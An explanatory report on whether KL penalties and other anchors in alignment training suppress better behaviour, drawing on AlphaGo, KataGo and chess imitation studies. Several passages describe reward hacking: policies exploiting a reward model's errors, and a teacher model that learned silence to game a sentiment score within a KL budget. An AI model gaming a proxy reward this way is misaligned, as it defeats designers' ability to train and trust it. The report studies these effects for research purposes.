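# Do conservative alignment objectives suppress better behaviour that the data never showed?

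## What an anchor does to behaviour outside the data

Conservative alignment objectives are training methods that keep an AI system close to behaviour its designers have some reason to trust, such as answers that people wrote, a log of past decisions, or the output of an earlier model. This restraint guards against a goal that the designers specified badly. It may also keep the system from behaving better than those examples, since doing so would mean departing from them. Researchers have encountered this problem in programs that play Go, chess and the negotiation game Diplomacy, in systems that learn from logged data, and in language models that learn from human ratings or automatic checks of their answers.

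A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to assign probabilities to its possible actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores a reply, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make replies with higher rewards more probable. Ideally the score would be the true reward, meaning what the designers want. In practice, training optimises a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. The proxy may be a suite of software tests or a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements.

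Human data comes in two main forms. Demonstration data gives examples of the desired behaviour, and preference data records which of several outputs a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used both. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train for outputs that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for moving away from the model trained on the contractors' answers.

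That penalty is an anchor, meaning any part of a training objective that keeps the policy near a dataset or a reference policy. The reference policy is the trusted or starting policy, here the imitating model. Designers add anchors because the proxy reward is least reliable where data is thin. A reward model learns from ratings of particular outputs, and its scores for anything else are extrapolations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid. Their results give this concern some support. When they trained models to summarise text, labellers preferred the version whose reward model kept receiving new ratings of the policy's output as the policy changed. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, the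 new ratings made no difference.

More recent work supports this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored answers against written grading criteria and found that over-optimisation did the most damage on questions unlike those in training. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Methods that learn from logged data have their own version of the anchor, called pessimism, which uses a cautiously low estimate of an action's value when there is little data about it.

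### The penalised objective and its solution

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a reply y that the trained policy π produces, divide its probability under π by its probability under the reference policy π_ref, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the replies that π produces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

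The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it rises far more when a policy adopts a rare reply than when it drops one. A policy that always gives a reply to which the reference assigned a probability of 0.001 has a divergence of about 6.9 nats. A policy that stops giving that reply, and otherwise copies the reference, has a divergence of 0.001 nats.

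The KL penalty subtracts this divergence, scaled by a coefficient β, from the expected reward:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The larger β is, the more reward the policy must gain for each step away from the reference. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this penalty was still the most popular anchor for training on human preferences in 2026. Another option is to stop training once the policy has moved a chosen distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping this way.

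The objective has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues stated its form in 2019, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Now take any other policy π and work out its divergence from π*. Substituting the definition gives

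KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging turns this into

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The left side is the objective. On the right, β·log Z is the same for every π, so the objective is highest when KL(π‖π*) is lowest, which happens only when π equals π* and the divergence is zero.

The best policy under the penalty, π*, multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Real training only approaches this target. Ziegler and colleagues could compute the optimum for one artificial reward, and they found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million training samples. Further training closed most of that gap.

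### Three replies

Consider three possible replies to one prompt. An ordinary reply has a reference probability of 0.9989 and a proxy reward of 1. An improved reply, which really is better, has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 2. The last is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores higher on the proxy reward without being better on the true reward. It has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 3. The formula gives these shares:

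| | Ordinary | Improved | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 99.89% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| β = 1 | 99.66% | 0.27% | 0.07% |
| β = 0.2 | 29.8% | 4.4% | 65.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| β = 0.1, exploit's reward cut to 1.5 | 4.3% | 95.6% | 0.06% |

With β at 1, the policy barely changes and the improved reply stays at about 0.3%. Lowering β to 0.2 raises its share to about 4%, but the exploit then has two thirds of the probability. At 0.1 the exploit has nearly all of it, and the improved reply is rarer than it was before training. The improved reply's share peaks at about 4.8%, near β = 0.22. If the true rewards of the three replies are 1, 2 and 0, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 raises the average proxy reward from 1.00 to 2.36 but reduces the average true reward from 1.00 to 0.39.

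The last row changes only the reward model's mistake, lowering the exploit's reward from 3 to 1.5. The same weak penalty that failed badly at 3 now gives the improved reply a probability of about 96%.

The reason is that a rare reply becomes as likely as a common one when its reward advantage equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, the improved reply needs an advantage of 0.69 over the ordinary one and has 1. The exploit needs 0.92 and has 2 in the first version of the example, but only 0.5 in the second.

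The penalty, and therefore the threshold, depends on how rare a reply is under the reference policy, not on how good it is. Quality affects the outcome only through the proxy reward, which the designers already distrusted. The exploit faces a slightly higher threshold here because the example makes it ten times rarer than the improvement. If the two reference probabilities were swapped, the improvement would face the higher threshold.

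### Three senses of "the data never showed it"

A novel improvement is behaviour that is absent from the data, or very rare in it, and scores higher on the true reward. "Absent from the data" can mean several things, but only one of them appears in the formula.

A KL penalty does not penalise behaviour just because no person in the dataset ever did it, since neural networks generalise. A language model, for example, gives appreciable probability to countless sentences that nobody has written.

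Behaviour may also be improbable, meaning that the reference policy gives it negligible probability. The penalty acts on this probability. A reply with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Language models seldom assign an exact zero, so the practical question is how small the probability is. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) uses the term "empirical support" for the correct answers whose probability exceeds some small threshold. Below the threshold, the penalty is not the only obstacle, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the policy produces. If the improved reply has a probability of 0.001 and training samples 64 replies to the prompt, it has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once.

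Finally, behaviour may be unjudged, meaning that no person or program ever rated anything like it. This affects how much we should trust the reward, but does not directly affect the reference probability.

These properties do not always occur together. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT judged text written by a model, so their rankings covered behaviour that no person had demonstrated. A new mathematical proof may be very improbable under the reference policy, yet a verifier (an automatic check of an answer, here a proof checker) can check it reliably even if it has never processed a similar one. In that case, an anchor offers little protection against reward errors and can suppress a valuable proof. The dangerous case is a reply that is fairly probable under the reference policy but that nobody has judged, because the penalty is small and the reward is a guess.

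### Lost improvements and admitted exploits

The case that anchors suppress good behaviour starts from the multiplication in the formula. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two replies at the optimum. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

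If the two replies earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio is the same for any β. Equal rewards are common when a verifier only records pass or fail. Suppose a verifier passes both the ordinary and the improved reply and fails the exploit. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to passing answers. The ordinary reply would then have about 99.9% of the probability and the improved one 0.1%. Weakening the anchor removes the exploit's share but doesn't make the improved reply more likely relative to the ordinary one, because both earn the same reward.

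Experiments also show a cost, though the evidence is narrower. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with a comparatively strong penalty (β = 0.04). The penalty delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially below that of the paper's own method, which the paper attributes to the policy staying too close to the base model. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolated a different cause. It fixed the average behaviour of a reference policy at a level worth 60% of the best possible performance, then narrowed the policy's spread around that average. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL term exploded, training became unstable and returns fell. The harm came from the reference giving almost no probability to other behaviour, and a reference with the same average but a wider spread would have left room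 to learn.

Lee and colleagues blame the anchor for suppressing rare but correct lines of reasoning, but they report that removing it invites reward hacking, their term for learning exploits. They prefer to keep the anchor and change the distribution it points to.

Anchors can also fail in the opposite way, by allowing the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trace this to the difference between a trusted person and a model of that person. Suppose demonstrators never take a certain harmful action, and a model trained to predict them gives it a probability of one in a thousand but is still an excellent predictor. A policy that copies the model exactly incurs no KL penalty, although its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

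Their main theorem is that this gap persists in unfamiliar situations however much data the model has. It concerns an idealised Bayesian predictor that assigns probability to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators, giving more weight to shorter programs. Each hypothesis that fits the record has a twin in which the demonstrators behave identically until some event that has never yet occurred, and pursue high reward from then on. No past data can separate the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, so the predictor has to leave it a fixed share of the probability. A policy that follows the twin after the event therefore diverges only modestly from the predictor. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and this provably happens extraordinarily slowly.

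Nobody can compute that ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The trained policy played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a separate classifier scored a student's replies. A KL budget capped the divergence over a whole episode at 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Silence drew an empty reply, which earned a neutral 0.5, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added almost nothing to the divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher showed the same behaviour less consistently.

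A policy allowed to diverge from the reference policy by 10 nats can make certain a behaviour that has about one chance in 22,000 under the reference policy. The exploit in the table needs only 9.2 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would meet a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the behaviour was probably absent from the human data, yet the limit allowed it. The experiment used one artificial reward and a handful of runs, and Cohen and colleagues do not present it as direct confirmation of the theorem. It does show that a cap on divergence from a model restricts behaviour less than it appears to. They also acknowledge that a penalty that prevents radically inhuman behaviour "could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence".

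### Closeness as the aim

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats closeness to the data as part of Bayesian inference. It rejects the description used so far in this report, in which designers accept that closeness in exchange for safety. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a set of probabilities held before the evidence arrives, and multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis accounts for the evidence. The solution π* has this form. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior, the updated set of probabilities. A strong penalty gives the evidence little weight, so the update is small. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for the trajectories of AI agents, so this interpretation is still in use.

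Korbak and colleagues argue that pure reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a few tied ones, and loses the original model's variety and fluency. They point out that methods which match a target distribution without maximising a reward also work well, and conclude that penalised training succeeds because of this matching. They acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing β and takes the reward model as given, although a policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

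How convincing this is depends on what the system is for. There is good reason to treat the reference policy as a prior when the goal is a faithful model of human text with some undesirable parts made less likely. That reason is weaker when the goal is to find the best available move or proof, and designers who also want variety there could reward it directly.

The two readings also lead to different judgements of the three replies. At β = 1, the prior odds against the improved reply are about 999 to 1, and its extra point of reward multiplies its odds by only 2.7, which leaves it with a probability of about 0.3%. A Bayesian would say that this is the correct conclusion from weak evidence. That is true if rarity under the reference policy is evidence of low quality, and often it is, since most things that people never write are not worth writing. But a reference policy that learned from people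 reflects their habits, so when good play or good reasoning departs from those habits, the prior counts against it for reasons unrelated to its merit.

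## Go: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and play that no human game contained

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Strong players had long relied on patterns from centuries of recorded games. Between 2015 and 2017 the AI company DeepMind built several versions of a program, AlphaGo, some of which learned from human games and one of which did not. Comparing them gives some idea of when human examples help a program and when they hold it back.

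### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group.

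They then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training started from human play, but the objective had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to it. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

A separate value network learned to estimate the winner from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one outcome. They replaced this data with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

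During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the move so far, and the rest of the formula is a bonus for moves the search has seldom tried. P is the probability that the human-trained network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant set by the designers. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end, and uses this average to update Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

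The network that imitated people was a better source of P than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, evaluated positions better when it learned from the stronger copy's games than from the imitating network's. AlphaGo therefore learned which moves to consider from human games, and learned to evaluate positions mostly from self-play.

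### Move 37 and Move 78

In March 2016 an improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised commentators because it went against long-established practice. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the chance of anyone playing it as 1 in 10,000. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, this figure was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move.

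AlphaGo could still choose move 37 because P affects only the bonus, which grows as the search goes on. For an untried move with a P of 0.0001, the bonus is 0.01c after 10,000 simulations and 0.1c after a million. A long enough search will therefore try even a move that people almost never play. Each time the search tries the move, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. Move 37 could become the most-tried move only if AlphaGo's evaluations favoured it.

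Self-play contributed much to those evaluations. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a personal blog post, argues that the move's value must have come from self-play, and that a different training run might never have explored such moves. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because AlphaGo's simulated games during the match also contributed to its evaluations.

A KL penalty suppresses rare moves more strongly, because it does not shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose the reward is the probability of winning, and the usual move in the position had a reference probability of 0.3, which made it 3,000 times as likely as Move 37. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so by the formula in the previous section, Move 37 needs a reward advantage of about 8β to become as likely as the usual move. If it raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, it would become the more likely move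 only with β below about 0.006. With β at 0.1, the usual move would still be about 1,800 times as likely.

The 5-point gain is only an illustration, and the real gain may have been smaller. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, re-evaluated the game with KataGo, a later open-source program, and found that AlphaGo's winning chances rose most sharply at move 50. Lee played the even-numbered moves, so that rise may reflect a mistake by him. At move 37, a very strong program preferred a move people would rarely consider, but that move probably did not decide the game by itself.

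After the match, Google wrote that AlphaGo could find solutions that humans "have been trained not to play or would not consider". Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, was similar. Google DeepMind gives it the same 1 in 10,000 odds as AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Anchoring AlphaGo to the network trained on human games would have discouraged both moves equally, although a person found one of them.

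Moves with such odds are also less rare as a group than individually. If 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of them about once every 50 turns, and most of those moves would be mistakes.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network whose random settings produced random play. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value estimate v. In each position of a self-play game, a tree search ran 1,600 simulations and produced a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it had tried each move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

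(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small term that discourages extreme network weights. The first part makes v a better prediction of z, the game's actual result. The second moves p towards π.

Silver and colleagues call search a "policy improvement operator" because moves chosen from π are usually much stronger than moves chosen from p. Looking ahead shows that some moves the network rates highly lead to trouble and some it rates poorly work well. Training builds those corrections into the network, and the improved network then guides a better search. Each round keeps the policy close to a reference, which is the output of a search that started from the previous policy. Unlike a fixed set of human games, that reference improves from round to round.

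This loop could still settle on a narrow style and never try anything else. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. In a position with 250 legal moves, this raises a move's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 on average. The search could still reject the move if it turned out badly. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network before it replaced that network in generating training games.

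In the most informative experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games. It reached 60.4% accuracy on its test data, and it predicted professional moves and results better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was an intermediate version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The Elo scale expresses playing strength, and a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. With five seconds per move, the ratings were:

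| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting point for self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Starting point and source of P | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Starting point and source of P | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

Search was worth 2,130 points to the final network, which without it was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan.

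Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same self-play games, the two main design changes added roughly 600 Elo points each. Together they come close to the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

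Master is the more useful comparison because it had the same architecture and self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating people. It still became far stronger than any human player, so starting from human data evidently does not prevent superhuman play if later training can depart from that data. The human start may have contributed to Master's 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero, but Master also used hand-designed inputs and fast simulated games that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

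During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Much of the human tradition was evidently sound, since a program trained without human games arrived at the same moves. It learned "ladders", long zigzag chases that are among the first things beginners learn, only late in training.

### What professionals learned from the programs

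If Move 37 and the new corner sequences were real improvements, people should have been able to benefit from them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016.

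They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the dataset had played before. These novel moves began to come earlier. Before the new programs arrived, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than established ones, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.09 points. Tradition had been a reasonable guide on average, but most of the disadvantage of departing from it disappeared once players had a better source of new ideas.

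Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of this. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean army players without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

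Other studies found more imitation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found that better play came with closer agreement with the program's suggestions, especially early in the game. The title of the same team's later paper, *The dual edges of AI* (2025), pairs advancing knowledge with "reducing diversity". Beheim (2025) studied more than 118,000 games from 1600 to 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* and concluded that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. This differs from Shin and colleagues' finding partly because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves of a game, where there was much less left to discover.

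The most recent study suggests that the change also began earlier. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of different groups and areas on the board depend on one another, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. The first rise coincided with earlier programs that used tree search, such as Crazy Stone, so AlphaGo cannot account for the whole change. General improvement is not an obvious explanation either, because higher-ranked players have less interdependent games than lower-ranked ones. Professionals now play positions closer to those of the engines, but the timing alone can't prove that they learned this from the engines.

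Results of games between professionals cannot show whether the whole profession has improved, because one player wins however well both play. These studies therefore need a program to judge the play, and the program may overrate moves that resemble its own.

### An exact score and an unreliable judge

Go lacks the main problem that anchors are meant to solve. The rules determine the winner, so the reward in self-play is the true reward. A program that departs from human practice and wins more games has therefore improved. Go also has only two sides, with opposed interests, so a player doesn't have to follow others' conventions, as it may in a game with more sides.

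During a game, however, a program relies on its learned estimate of who is winning, and that estimate can be badly wrong in positions that were rare in its training games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the network's weights.

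The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped this. The second, trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to play well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

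The adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games online. The adversary's wins were valid under the rules. KataGo had misjudged the positions, and millions of games against itself had not exposed the error.

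KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from such positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three broader defences:

- **Training on prepared positions.** Later versions of KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that the defence had needed.
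- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the final defender at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the defender's compute.
- **A different architecture.** A vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly, also lost to ring attacks.

Later work has reduced the weakness, but only in a limited test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with conventional ones. In games starting from 24 positions with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat a conventional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, the test that the earlier defences had failed. In October 2026 Cerioli and colleagues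 still listed errors of this kind as a reason to be cautious about using an engine as a judge.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, since practising against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But Ju and colleagues tested networks trained without self-play, to predict the moves in a million games between strong human players, and the conventional one still lost most of its games to the adversary. It had not learned the defence, which people can explain to a novice in a few words. Anchoring KataGo to such a network might have kept it out of some of these positions, but would probably have helped little once a ring was on the board.

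## Chess imitators that outplay the players they copied

The Go network that learned only to predict human moves soon lost to a self-taught one, which suggests that an imitator can't outperform the people it copies. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, comes close to including this limit in its definition of imitation learning, saying that the aim is to replicate an expert's behaviour, "not to discover new or superior strategies". Chess is a good way to test whether the limit holds, because researchers can train a program on games between weak players and then measure how well it plays.

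### Exact copies and favourite moves

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove one version of the ceiling. Suppose that each decision in the data is equally likely to come from any of k experts, and that a model with unlimited data learns to predict those decisions perfectly. It then gives each move the average of the probabilities that the experts gave it:

p(move) = (1/k) · Σ_i p_i(move)

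A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its probabilities. A model that samples its moves from the average of the experts' probabilities therefore has an expected reward equal to the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

Designers can change how the model samples moves by adjusting a setting called the temperature, τ. It usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model gives its most likely move 40% and two others 30% each, a temperature of 0.1 raises the 40% to about 90%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always plays its most likely move.

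Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data listed each game's moves and result, but did not show the board, explain the rules or indicate which moves were good. The researchers then rated the models by playing them against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

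At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. At that rating, the model capped at 1,000 should score more than 90% against the strongest players in its training data. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model with a cap of 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

### A vote among the players

The imitators outplay the players they copied because always playing the favourite move works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move 60% of the time and err independently. All three find it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two find it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 such players, the figure is about 75%. Real mistakes are also spread over many bad moves, so the best move can be the favourite even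 when fewer than half the players find it.

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate 100 games by the model with the lowest cap, comparing each move with 100 samples at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mostly removes blunders, the single bad moves that can lose a weak player an otherwise reasonable game.

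The vote doesn't protect against mistakes that players share. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, a model that always plays the most popular move falls into it every time. The vote also discards rare good moves along with rare blunders. In the formula for π* in the first section, lowering the temperature is equivalent to using the logarithm of a move's reference probability as its reward, so only moves that are already popular become more likely. Always playing a favourite with a probability of 40% takes the policy 0.92 nats from the reference, compared with 9.2 nats for a move as rare as AlphaGo's Move 37. A low temperature makes such rare moves even less likely.

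Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1,500 does not resemble one rated 2,000 who makes random errors, whereas a player rated 1,000 does resemble a 1,500 who makes random errors. They found that players' choices were indeed less varied at higher caps, but they could measure this only in positions that recurred often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The three models were also the same size and all played without a view of the board, so a limit on what such a network can learn could produce the same pattern.

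A later imitator, from *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), had a larger network and better data, about a billion games between players rated at least 1,800. It beat the model with the 1,500 cap by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws. Badanin then trained a separate copy on the games of each of 14 top players, past and present. Most copies predicted their player's moves better after this training, but their strength stayed within 40 Elo points of the starting model's. The copy that moved closest to its player, Hikaru Nakamura, lost the most strength. One likely reason is that a game record contains a grandmaster's moves but not the calculation behind them. An imitator may therefore stay far below its demonstrator.

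Badanin also trained a small language model to describe playing styles by copying a larger one. Always choosing the most likely words removed the random variation in the larger model's descriptions, but the small model still contradicted the facts of the game in 4.5% of its descriptions, the same rate as the larger model. After Badanin removed the training examples in which an automatic check had found contradictions, the rate fell to 0.5%. The check supplied information that the copying could not. Badanin measured the 0.5% rate with the same check, so that figure doesn't cover other kinds of errors.

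### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They tested each by training language models on text about the people and places of a fictional world, written by simulated experts.

Skill denoising, the vote described above, requires experts who write about the same questions and make uncorrelated errors. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than a single expert.

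Skill selection applies when experts know different things, and each expert must contribute more of the data on the subjects they know best. Suppose two experts are always right in their own half of a field and right half the time in the other, so each averages 75%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own half, a model that copies the mixture exactly is right 95% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof above, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and a model trained on enough experts became almost perfectly accurate.

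In skill generalisation, no expert knows the answer, but it follows from facts that different experts know. For example, one expert may know which country a person was born in, and another may know that country's capital. The data must include enough examples of this kind of combination for the model to learn the general rule. Abreu and colleagues gave their model 80,000 examples that each lay within one expert's knowledge. It correctly answered 34% of questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's score to over 60%.

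Nobody in the data gave those answers, but they combine known facts using a step that the data also demonstrates. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not capture "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. So imitation can produce a better average of known play and new combinations of it, but neither study shows how it could produce a strategy that nobody in the data had used.

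### Extrapolating from a ranking

Another approach is to infer what the demonstrators were trying to do, then train a system to do it better. Older methods chose a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour was nearly optimal, which left a system trained on that reward little room to improve on the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead learned a reward that scored higher-ranked demonstrations above lower-ranked ones. If faster runs rank higher, for example, the learned reward may keep rising at speeds no demonstration reached. Policies trained on such rewards often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

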